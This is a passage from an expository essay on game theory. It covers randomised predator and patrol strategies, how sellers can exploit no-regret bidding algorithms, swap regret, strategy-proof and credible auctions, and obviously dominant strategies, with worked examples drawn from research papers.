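David Humphries and Peter Driver argued in 1970 that many animals zigzag, spin or bounce when they flee because irregular movement keeps predators from learning countermeasures. They called such behaviour *protean*. Experiments in which people hunt moving targets on a screen give this idea some support. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (2020) describes an experiment in which people caught predictable targets more often than erratic ones. In another experiment, however, erratic movement reduced the hunters' accuracy only when it was combined with predictable movement, and complicated but fully predictable paths, such as spirals, were also hard to follow.

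Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested the idea on real predators that could adapt. The predators were blue acara cichlids, which hunt guppies, and the prey was an artificial item that a robot under the tank moved with magnets. When a fish came within 27 cm, the prey fled in a straight line. For some fish it always fled at the same angle to their approach, and for others the angle was random each time. Each fish had 20 trials, for a total of 540.

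Fish with predictable prey learned to approach faster if the prey usually fled directly away from them, since such prey took longer to catch. Fish with unpredictable prey couldn't adjust their speed in advance, so they approached at an intermediate speed. They also accelerated harder during the chase, at least when the prey fled at a sharp angle. Both groups took about the same time to catch the prey, so random escapes gave it no measurable protection.

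This counts against a general claim that unpredictability protects prey, but it fits the reasoning behind mixed strategies. A random choice protects the prey only if the predator has to commit before seeing which way the prey goes, and a cichlid can change course afterward. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou expect that random escapes may work better against ambush hunters, which can hardly correct a strike. They add that accelerating harder might tire a predator in a long chase or make it look for easier prey.

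Moving predictably may be the best way to escape a slow pursuer. *The scent of fear makes sea urchins go ballistic* (2021) found that sea urchins moved in straighter, more predictable lines when they sensed a predatory snail. According to the study, the snail simply follows its prey, so speed and distance matter more than surprise.

### How far the comparison with menus goes

A predator is like a menu-setter because it decides which safe options exist. The prey can always feed in either patch, but a safe meal worth 3 is available only on days when the predator searches the poor patch. If the predator goes where prey usually feed, the prey's policy affects how often that meal is available, just as a driver's policy affected how often the man on the street made his offer.

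The predator doesn't offer the prey a set of options, though. The prey usually has to choose before it knows which patch is safe, so it can't learn from an offer or turn one down. It also doesn't need to reason about any of this, because natural selection favours habits that have worked against past predators. That may be why newts avoid warm water even when the nymph beside them isn't following them. An even split doesn't require any single animal to randomise either. Half the population could always feed in the rich patch and the other half in the poor one, and a predator that couldn't tell them apart would face the same odds as if each animal chose at random. Biology therefore offers evidence about which habits survive, but it doesn't show that an agent that works out its own policy should reason in the same way.

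### Patrols that attackers can watch

Security patrols involve the same kind of game, but with people who plan on both sides. Suppose there is one patrol for two airport terminals. An unguarded attack does damage worth 3 at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and an attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and does damage worth 1. If it guards A with probability c, an attack does average damage of

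at A: 3(1 − c)

at B: c

These are equal when c is three quarters, and the average damage is then 0.75 wherever the attacker strikes. The schedule works even if the attacker knows c, as long as he doesn't know where the patrol is on the day. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes such attackers, who can watch long enough to learn how often guards visit a target but can't be sure when. If the attacker can see where the patrol is before he strikes, he does damage worth 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, or 1.5 on average, so randomising is then worse than always guarding A.

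*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems that plan such patrols by modelling the defender as committing to a random schedule that the attacker observes before choosing a target. Police at Los Angeles airport began using one of these systems, ARMOR, in 2007 and kept it for ten years. Attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR prevents them, although police reported seizing more guns and drugs after they introduced it.

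Fare evasion on Los Angeles trains is common enough to allow a better test. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. In a 21-day comparison in 2013, officers using a revised system that allowed for interruptions caught significantly more evaders than those on the usual patrols. In a Ugandan national park, rangers spent eight months checking 27 areas that a related program had rated as high or low risk for poaching. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This shows that the program could predict where poachers had been going, but it doesn't show whether they would move once the rangers changed their routes.

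It can matter whether the attacker is watching at all. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, illustrate this with a small abstract game between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses the row, and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses c | Follower chooses d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

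Option a strictly dominates b for the leader, so if both players choose at the same time, the leader should choose a. The follower will respond with c, and the leader gets 1. But suppose the leader can commit to choosing a and b half the time each, and the follower sees this mix before choosing. Then c and d are each worth 0.5 to the follower. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. Using b slightly more often would make d strictly better for the follower. The leader therefore does better by committing to use a strictly dominated option about half the time, because the follower's choice depends on the mix.

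Korzhyk and colleagues prove that many patrol problems don't create this conflict. If the attacker can strike only one target, and any patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them, the best schedule against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium schedule against one who doesn't. The defender can then use that schedule without knowing whether anyone is watching. When attackers can strike several targets at once, this result fails in a relatively large share of the games they tested.

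## Repeated offers to an agent that learns

A program that buys advertising slots tries different bids, records what each one earns and gradually favours those that do well. Although it starts without a fixed way of bidding, its learning rule is itself a policy, because the rule determines how the program will bid after any series of offers. A seller who knows the rule can choose early offers to influence what the program learns.

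### Regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by its *regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by using the single best action in every round. If u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and a_t is the action the learner chose, its average regret after T rounds is

regret = (1/T) × [max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t)]

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever payoffs it meets.

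Always choosing the action with the highest total so far does not achieve this. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers an opponent who assigns a payoff of 0 to the action the learner is about to choose and 1 to the other. The learner gets nothing, although using one of the two actions throughout would have yielded at least half the maximum. The same opponent defeats any rule that doesn't randomise.

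A standard rule that works is *exponential weights*. It gives each action a weight, raises that weight by a fixed percentage for each unit of payoff the action would have earned, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. With k actions, T rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable percentage, average regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / T). For ten possible bids and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.03.

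In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call exponential weights and several other common rules *mean-based*. If action i's total so far is more than γT below action j's, a mean-based learner chooses i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. So the learner nearly always chooses an action whose total is the highest or close to it.

Regret can leave out better outcomes when someone else makes the offers, because the standard model, as Hartline explains, assumes that an action affects the payoff only in the current round. Suppose the responder from the ten-coin game every day meets the same proposer, who always offers one coin. If she accepts every time, she has no regret, because refusing those offers would have earned her nothing. If he had known she would refuse anything below nine, he might have offered nine. Her regret doesn't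 include that better offer because she never received it.

The no-regret condition even prevents her from holding out for a better offer. Each time she refuses one coin, her total regret grows by one coin, so if the proposer keeps offering one coin, a no-regret learner has to accept nearly every time.

### Free slots first, high prices later

Braverman and colleagues show how a seller can exploit a mean-based learner's memory. In their example, set here in dollars and over 1,200 rounds, the seller has one advertising slot in each round. The slot is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, at random. The buyer's program receives the value before it bids and keeps a separate record for each of the three values.

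The seller can earn at most $1,200 with a fixed price. The seller can do this by charging $1 and selling all 1,200 slots, charging $2 and selling the 600 that are worth at least that much, or charging $4 and selling 300.

Now suppose the program can either bid $4 or stay out. A bid of $4 always wins, but the seller charges nothing for the first 600 slots and $4 for each slot after that. The program learns in the first half that bidding $4 is profitable at every value. In the second half, it keeps bidding until its losses have used up those profits:

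| Value of the slot | Slots taken free | Slots bought at $4 | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 150 | 150 | $600 |
| $2 | 150 | 150 | $0 |
| $1 | 300 | 100 | $0 |

For slots worth $1, the program gains $300 in the first half and then loses $3 on each purchase, so it stops after about 100 purchases, near round 800. For slots worth $2, its earlier profits last until the final round. The seller collects 400 × $4 = $1,600, a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

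The program has no regret at any of the three values. For slots worth $1, never bidding would also have gained $0, and always bidding would have lost $600. A program that took the free slots and then stopped would have gained $1,200, but that comparison is also misleading, because a seller who expected the buyer to stop would not have given away 600 slots.

The buyer may not even be worse off in this example. If the seller had to set a fixed price, the buyer would gain $1,200 at $1, $600 at $2 and nothing at $4, and the seller would have no reason to prefer any of these prices. The mean-based program gains $600.

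With more bids on the menu, however, the seller's revenue can approach the slots' full value, which is $2,400 in the example. Each bid is a bargain at first and later costs more than the slot is worth. The seller times these changes so that the program buys every slot and finishes with almost no gain. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, because the same auction works for all distributions. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for any number of mean-based buyers whose values follow the same distribution. Their auction alternates between ordinary bidding and large surcharges, and they call it fairly impractical.

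Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer does not know the seller's plan and cannot tell whether high prices are permanent or a brief exception, so paying $4 for a slot worth $1 is less foolish than it looks to someone who knows the plan. They also cite earlier research in which most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing were consistent with low regret. This evidence makes no-regret learning a reasonable model of real bidders, but it does not show that they use mean-based rules.

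### A bidder who never makes a dominated bid

Rejecting dominated bids does not reliably protect a buyer, because the seller's choice of auction determines whether dominance rules out a bid of $4 for a slot worth $1. When winners pay what they bid, bidding more than the slot is worth can only lose money, so staying out weakly dominates it. In the auction with free slots, staying out did not dominate a bid of $4, because that bid was the only way to get a slot.

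Braverman and colleagues call a bidder *clever* if it deletes every dominated bid and learns only which of the remaining bids to use. They ask what a seller can earn from clever, mean-based bidders in auctions where overbidding is dominated. The example now has two bids. A $2 bid always wins and costs $2. A $1 bid wins nothing in the first 400 rounds, and after that it wins and costs $1.

- For slots worth $1, the clever program bids only $1. It wins 400 slots in the last 800 rounds and pays $400.
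- For slots worth $2, it bids $2 in the first 400 rounds and $1 afterwards, and pays $200 in each period. At first it gains nothing from either bid, but the seller could break the tie by charging $1.99.
- For slots worth $4, it bids $2 throughout and pays $600. By round 400, the $2 bid has built up a lead of $200. The $1 bid then gains $1 more per slot, but it needs all 200 remaining slots of this value to catch up.

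The seller earns $1,400, less than the $1,600 from the first auction but more than the $1,200 from a fixed price. Ruling out dominated bids protects the buyer from paying more than a slot is worth, but the program can still pay $2 for slots it could have had for $1, because neither bid dominates the other across the whole sale.

Against a clever, mean-based bidder, the seller's best method is to charge winners what they bid and lower the minimum bid over time. Depending on how values vary, this can earn many times more than the best fixed price or only a tiny fraction of the slots' full value. Suppose values can be as high as H and are spread so that every fixed price earns about 1 per round. Then the slots' average value grows as ln H, while the seller's revenue from a clever bidder grows only as ln ln H. Cai and colleagues find that a falling minimum bid is not always best with several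 clever bidders.

### Learning from how one treats other values

The program could have noticed from its own behaviour that it would have gained more by treating some slots as if they were worth less. In the auction with two bids, it won every slot, but paid an average of $1.33 for those worth $2 and $2 for those worth $4. It would have done better to treat the $4 slots as if they were worth $2. In the auction with free slots, it gained nothing on the $2 slots, but would have gained $200 by treating them as if they were worth $1 and stopping at round 800.

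Braverman and colleagues build a learning rule around this idea. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each value and gives each learner some extra actions. Each extra action is to bid as the program would if the slot had a particular lower value. If one of these actions does better over time, the learner switches to it. The program therefore has no regret about any fixed bid or about not having acted as if the slot were worth less.

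The seller can then earn no more per round than it would from the best fixed price, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero as the sale goes on. The reason is that each buyer value has an average chance of winning and an average payment over the whole sale, and a seller could offer those averages as a menu in a single sale. Since the buyer would not have gained by acting as if its value were lower, that single sale would earn about as much as the repeated sale earns per round. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that no menu in a single sale to one buyer earns more than the best fixed price. The rule also works with several bidders if all of them use a slightly extended version.

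### Swap regret

The same idea applies beyond auctions, in the form of *swap regret*. Ordinary regret asks whether one fixed action would have done better in every round. Swap regret looks separately at the rounds in which the learner chose each action, and asks whether a different action would have done better in those rounds. If π is a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one, total swap regret is

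max over π of Σ [u_t(π(a_t)) − u_t(a_t)]

A no-swap-regret learner keeps the average of this sum per round close to zero. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use a small game to show what difference this makes. In the version below, the opponent chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the opponent's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
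|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's *Stackelberg value* is the most he can get by committing to one mix of rows that the learner sees and responds to, with ties broken in his favor. It is 0 in this game. To get more than 0, he would need the learner to choose Right while he plays Bottom more than half the time, but the learner would then choose Middle.

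Against a mean-based learner, he can do much better over 1,000 rounds:

1. He plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner chooses Left and gains 50 in total, and the opponent gets 0. Choosing Middle every time would have cost the learner 500.
2. He then plays Bottom for 500 rounds. After about 50 of them, the learner's gain from Left is gone and Right has the highest total, at 0.
3. Middle now earns 1 a round, but it is still recovering from its loss of 500. The learner therefore chooses Right for the last 450 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 each time.

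The opponent ends with about 900, or 0.9 a round. The learner ends with 0 and has no ordinary regret, because Middle and Right would each have earned 0 over the whole game and Left would have lost 450. But its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each round in which the learner chose Right. A no-swap-regret learner would switch to Middle.

Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. The reasoning goes as follows:

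1. Take all the rounds in which the learner chose action b, and work out how often the opponent used each of his actions in those rounds.
2. Action b must be close to a best response to that mix, or the learner would have swap regret.
3. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can get from any mix when the learner makes a best response to it. So he averages no more than that in these rounds.
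4. The same is true of the rounds for every other action, and therefore of the whole game.

If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the opponent can also get almost that much from any no-regret learner by repeating the best mix, adjusted slightly to avoid ties. He therefore gains almost nothing by changing his plan over time against a no-swap-regret learner. But such a learner is still a follower, in that it does not refuse bad offers to win better ones, as the responder who demands nine coins does.

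If a learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already implies no swap regret. Yet the advertising program in the first auction could only bid or stay out, and the seller still earned more from it than any fixed price would have. Unlike in Deng and colleagues' games, the slots in that auction varied in value, and regret about bidding as if a slot had another value played the same role that swap regret plays in their games.

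### Dominance between algorithms

A learner's designer can use dominance to compare whole algorithms instead of single actions. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) assume the learner knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the opponent, knowing it, chooses its best response. One algorithm dominates another if it gives the learner at least as high a long-run average payoff whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and a higher one for some of them.

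The states in this comparison are the opponent's possible payoffs. His response to the algorithm is part of the outcome, so the comparison avoids the mistake of treating his actions as fixed. It still requires that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect which opponent the learner meets. If dishonest sellers looked for buyers with a particular algorithm, the comparison would not be enough to show which algorithm is better.

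An algorithm also gives the opponent a menu. Its *asymptotic menu* is the set of results he can bring about over a long game, where a result is how often each combination of his action and the learner's occurs. This reverses the usual roles, because the learner's designer writes the menu and the opponent picks from it. The opponent can always repeat one mix of actions for ever, so for every such mix the designer must include some response by the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this is the only restriction, apart from the technical requirement that the menu be a closed, convex set.

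All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, even if they work very differently, as long as the learner has no weakly dominated actions. It consists of every mix the opponent could play, paired with a best response by the learner, and all averages of such pairs. Every other no-regret algorithm offers at least this much and often more. Some of the extra results can be bad for the learner, as in the following game, where the numbers are the learner's payoffs:

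| | Opponent plays N | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 |
| C | −3 | 3 |

Suppose the learner is mean-based and the game lasts 600 rounds. For the first 300 rounds, the opponent plays Y two thirds of the time. B and C are then equally good, and he can adjust his play slightly so that the learner chooses C and gains 300. He then plays N in every remaining round. C's total falls quickly, but B's total takes 300 rounds to fall from 300 to 0, so the learner chooses B and loses the 300 it gained. It has no ordinary regret, but it would have kept the 300 if it had replaced B with A.

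A total of 0 is also the worst result a no-regret learner can get in this game, apart from small losses while it learns. Offering this extra way of reaching 0 is a mistake. Suppose the designer changes the algorithm to remove it from the menu but keep every other corner. An opponent who would have picked it must now pick something else, which can't be worse for the learner. Other opponents are unaffected. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that at least one opponent then leaves the learner strictly better off, so the new algorithm dominates the old one.

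This argument works only if the menu has finitely many corners, because otherwise removing one corner may change nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the menus of a large family of standard algorithms, including exponential weights, meet this condition in this game, so other algorithms dominate all of them here. More generally, a no-regret algorithm with such a menu is undominated exactly when its menu has the same worst results as the no-swap-regret menu, so no algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm.

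However, infinitely many other algorithms are undominated. A designer can start with the no-swap-regret menu and add any results that leave the learner without regret and above its guaranteed minimum. Even an algorithm that learns nothing can be undominated. In the game above, the learner's best result is 3, when it plays C and the opponent plays Y. Always playing C is undominated, although a hostile opponent could respond with N in every round. This algorithm can be compared with no-swap-regret learning against two opponents. The first wants to hurt the learner. The second gets 2 when it plays N and the learner plays A, 1 when it plays Y and the learner plays C, and nothing otherwise.

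| Learner's average payoff | Hostile opponent | Second opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No-swap-regret learning | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | −3 | 3 |

The second opponent would most like to play N against A, and a no-swap-regret learner lets him do so. Against a learner that always plays C, he can do no better than Y. The responder with ten coins faced the same trade-off. A fixed demand does well against an opponent who adapts to it and badly against one who does not. Dominance can rule out exponential weights in some games, but it doesn't determine how much to risk for a better offer.

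An exploitable learner can also do well if its opponent's plan happens to suit both. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) contains a related result about prices. One seller sets prices with any no-regret algorithm, and a competitor then picks prices that earn at least as much as random ones would. Both sellers earn a substantial share of a monopolist's profit, at their customers' expense, even if the competitor never reacts to the first seller's prices. The proofs guarantee only a small share, but numerical calculations suggest that prices reach about 74% of the monopoly level.

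### Private information and several learners

The results on menus first covered games in which each side makes one choice per round and nobody has private information. Auctions usually involve private values, and bargaining involves several moves in a row. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to both kinds of game, which it treats as *polytope games*.

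Swap regret is harder to define in these games. Suppose a learner answers two yes-or-no questions in each round and says yes to each half the time. It might always give the same answer to both, or always give opposite answers. If its payoff depends only on how often it says yes to each question, both habits earn the same payoff. But a rule such as "replace two yeses with two noes" changes the first habit and has no effect on the second, so the learner's swap regret depends on how one describes its behaviour.

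The 2025 paper solves this with *profile swap regret*. This measure divides the average record of both sides' play into parts, each pairing one strategy of the learner with one of the opponent, and adds up how much the learner could have gained by playing a best response in each part. The record can be divided in many ways, and the measure uses the division that gives the smallest total.

A learner holds every opponent to the Stackelberg value if and only if it keeps this measure low. Algorithms that keep it low are also undominated and share the smallest possible menu. Calculating profile swap regret for a given record is NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can keep the total growing no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. By contrast, *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) notes that minimising the strictest version of swap regret is intractable.

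Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, describe a further problem that arises when several learners face the same opponent. They imagine sellers in an online marketplace whose owner sets the rules and has more data than any of them. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. One likely reason is that the owner can get independent algorithms to change their behaviour at the same moment, which produces combinations of behaviour that a fixed strategy would not.

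Collina and colleagues construct a set of algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, without requiring the sellers to share random numbers, which competitors may be unwilling to do and regulators may not allow. But the algorithms must find a Nash equilibrium of a new game in every round, which can take an impractical amount of computation. They prove that no efficient algorithms can do the same in all games, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Individual protection was enough in Braverman and colleagues' auctions only because the sale of a single item has a much simpler structure.

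### Time and knowledge

All these guarantees concern long-run averages, and no-swap-regret learning can take a long time to reach them. With k actions, exponential weights needs a number of rounds proportional to (ln k)/ε² to bring average regret below ε. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), the classic algorithm for swap regret needs roughly k/ε². Going from ten possible bids to a thousand therefore triples the rounds needed for exponential weights, but multiplies those needed for the swap-regret algorithm by about a hundred. Newer swap-regret algorithms depend much less on the number of actions, but the rounds they need grow exponentially as ε shrinks.

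The delay can lose an agent more than the protection saves. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024) simulated a range of two-player games. In many of them, no-swap-regret players earned less than ordinary no-regret players, mainly because they learned more slowly. The gap narrowed when the researchers tried to equalise the learning speeds, and in some random games with seven actions per player the no-swap-regret players did noticeably better. Most of the opponents were also learning, so the simulations are weak evidence about a seller who plans the whole series of offers in advance.

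Such a seller needs some knowledge of the buyer. In the advertising example, the seller needs to know only that the program is mean-based, and the seller can fix all the prices before the first round. In other games, the opponent needs more than this. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) points out that each of the opponent's actions changes the learner's experience, which changes its later responses. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, even for an opponent who knows the learner's payoffs, according to earlier work cited in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025).

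An opponent who has to infer the learner's payoffs from its behaviour can himself be manipulated. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that acts as if its payoffs were different. It punishes the opponent whenever he comes close to his Stackelberg strategy and otherwise follows an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm. The opponent may then give up that strategy, even if he started with correct advice about the learner's payoffs. The learner's swap regret stays low throughout, so a no-swap-regret guarantee does not ensure that the learner responds honestly.

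## Menus designed so that dominance can be trusted

The advertising program needed protection from a seller who knew how it learned. A market designer can instead write the rules so that participants don't need such protection. Economists call a procedure that turns people's reports into an outcome a *mechanism*. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting true preferences never gives a participant an outcome worse than another report would, whatever the others do.

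### A menu that ignores the report

A mechanism is strategy-proof if each participant's menu does not depend on her own report. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, describe such a mechanism in two steps:

1. The other participants' reports determine what is on her menu.
2. She gets whichever item on the menu her own report ranks highest.

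She can't change the menu in step 1, and a truthful report gets her the best item in step 2.

Every strategy-proof mechanism has this form, even if its rules look different. When the others' reports are fixed, there is a list of everything a participant could get by sending one report or another, and the list is the same whatever she actually sends. If the truth got her anything less than the best item on it, she would do better to lie, and the mechanism would not be strategy-proof. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) credits this theorem to the economist Peter Hammond, who published it in 1979. Economists also call it the *taxation principle*, because a tax schedule fixes what each income leaves after tax and people choose from that list. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) adds that Hammond's result was for large economies. With only a few participants, each person's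 menu depends on what the others report.

School admissions show what happens when the condition fails. Ann prefers school A, then B, then C, and each school has one place. Ben wants A and has priority over her there. Cal wants B, where Ann has priority over him. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, discuss a rule that Boston once used, under which seats at other schools could fill while a school was considering a student's application. If Ann ranks the schools truthfully under this rule, she loses A to Ben and then finds that Cal has taken B. If she ranks B first, she gets it, so her report affects her menu.

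Boston switched to *deferred acceptance*, in which a school holds each applicant only provisionally. School B now drops Cal when Ann applies, so Ann's menu is B and C whatever she reports. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that this menu can be found directly by having the schools make offers to everyone except Ann, then listing each school that prefers her to the student it ends up with. The usual description of deferred acceptance doesn't make the menu clear, and many people don't trust the procedure. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) reports that 17% of surveyed medical graduates said they had submitted an untruthful ranking to the similar system that assigns their first jobs.

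### A second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth $10 to Dana. Her menu has two items: the lamp at the highest price anyone else has bid, or no lamp and no payment. Her own bid only decides which of the two she gets. Her gain in dollars is as follows:

| Dana's bid | Highest other bid is $5 | $9 | $12 |
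|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| $13 | 5 | 1 | −2 |

Bidding $10 weakly dominates both alternatives. If winners paid their own bids, the price on Dana's menu would depend on what she bid. Bidding $10 would then never gain her anything, and $7 would weakly dominate it. How far below $10 she should bid would depend on what she expected the others to bid.

The table assumes that the lamp is worth $10 to Dana whatever the others know about it. In an auction for an oil field, rivals' bids are evidence of how much oil there is, so a bidder can't draw up such a table.

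It also assumes that the others' bids don't respond to how she bids. They can't see a sealed bid, but they may know her reputation. If entering the auction costs a rival $1 and Dana is known to bid $50 for every lamp, rivals may stay away and let her have lamps for almost nothing. Overbidding is then the better policy, although $10 is still the best bid against any set of rivals who turn up. Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) points out that the theory treats the rules as the entire interaction, so nobody can pay a rival or throw a brick through their window afterwards. It also notes that a game with dominant strategies usually loses them when people play it repeatedly.

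### When the seller can cheat

Dana also relies on the seller to charge the right price. Suppose she bids $100 for a painting that is worth $100 to her, and the next-highest bid is $60. The seller tells her that someone else bid $99. Dana knows only that she won and owes $99. This could have happened in an honest auction, so her observation has what Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an "innocent explanation".

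If the seller always does this, winners in effect pay what they bid. Dana gains $1 by bidding $100, but she would have gained $31 by bidding $70. Truthful bidding no longer dominates, even though the published rules are still strategy-proof.

Akbarpour and Li give several real cases. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot. Some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out invented bids to suggest more demand.

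An auction is *credible* if the seller does at least as well by following the rules as by any cheating that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation. Akbarpour and Li assume that the seller talks to each bidder privately, that only winners pay, and that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Among the auctions that then earn the seller the most, they find that none has all three of the following properties:

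| Auction | One sealed bid each | Truthful bidding dominates | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy only if the winner's payment depends on the other bids. But a seller who has collected all the sealed bids can misreport the other bids to the winner. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, so the seller never learns how high the winner would have gone.

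That ignorance keeps the seller honest. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the painting is worth nothing to the seller, and Dana's last rival drops out at $60. The rules give Dana the painting for $60. If the seller invents bids to push the price up to p, the chance that Dana is still bidding is (100 − p)/40, so the seller expects to receive

p × (100 − p)/40

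The seller's expected revenue is $60 at a price of $60, $52.50 at $70 and $40 at $80. Inventing bids would increase that revenue only when the price is below $50, and the seller can get the same benefit honestly by announcing a minimum price of $50 at the start.

If the seller can predict Dana's limit, perhaps from her past bids, the seller can push the price to just under $100 without risk. Staying in is still Dana's best option at every step, because quitting gains her nothing. But if she were known to quit at $70, she would get the painting for about $70 at most.

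Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that when the seller's cost is private, even the best auction in which winners pay their own bids is no longer credible, but an ascending auction still can be. An ascending auction may be too slow, however, since some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. Making bids public would also solve the problem, but bidders often want privacy.

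### Dominance without comparing columns

Dana has to compare bids within each column of the table to see that $10 is her best bid in the second-price auction. Li (2017) considers someone who knows the possible results of each bid but can't compare them case by case. Such a bidder sees that $13 might gain her $5 and that $10 might gain her nothing, so $13 can look attractive.

A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, counting from the point where the two first differ. Suppose the price in an ascending auction for the lamp has reached $6. Dana gets nothing if she quits, and at worst nothing if she stays in until $10, so staying in until $10 is obviously dominant. A mechanism that offers everyone such a strategy is *obviously strategy-proof*.

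Miyashita and Nakamura (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, note that a bidder might overbid because she imagines that an aggressive bid would make her rivals bid less. She is then evaluating each of her possible bids against different rival bids, instead of holding the rivals' bids fixed. They also note that obvious dominance does not rule out any bid in a second-price auction.

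Besides helping confused bidders, this stricter test doesn't require act-state independence. If the worst result of one act is at least as good as the best result of another, the first act is at least as good however the choice affects the state. The misleading dominance argument about the parked car fails the test, because refusing can cost $400 while paying can cost as little as $10. The argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes also fails, because taking both may yield only $1,000 while taking one may yield $1 million.

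Li also connects the test to cheating by the organiser. Suppose an organiser can make binding promises to each participant only about things that participant can observe. Li proves that the organiser can then carry out exactly those rules that have an obviously strategy-proof version.

He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups played second-price auctions and others played ascending ones. The groups then tried an unfamiliar version in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. In a third game, players took turns receiving one of four cash prizes. They either ranked the prizes in advance or picked from those left when their turn came. Another 404 people played the prize game once, for stakes twelve times as high.

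| | Sealed bids or rankings | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, average error in second-highest bid, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize game, share ending in the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
| Prize game played once | 40% | 8% |

These differences are large, since a winning bidder who played perfectly could expect to make only about $4 in the ordinary auction. But obvious dominance may not explain all of them. Bidders in Li's ascending auctions could also see how many rivals remained. Zhu and colleagues cite a later experiment in which seeing the rising price and learning when others quit both improved bidding, while making decisions step by step added no significant improvement. In the prize game, the step-by-step version shows each player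 her actual menu, which may be most of what people need.

Obvious strategy-proofness is also hard to achieve. Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for most patterns of school priorities. When a seller has several items that can replace one another and buyers' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the maximum expected benefit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly people would play a mechanism that could achieve more.

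### Simple enough without a dominant strategy

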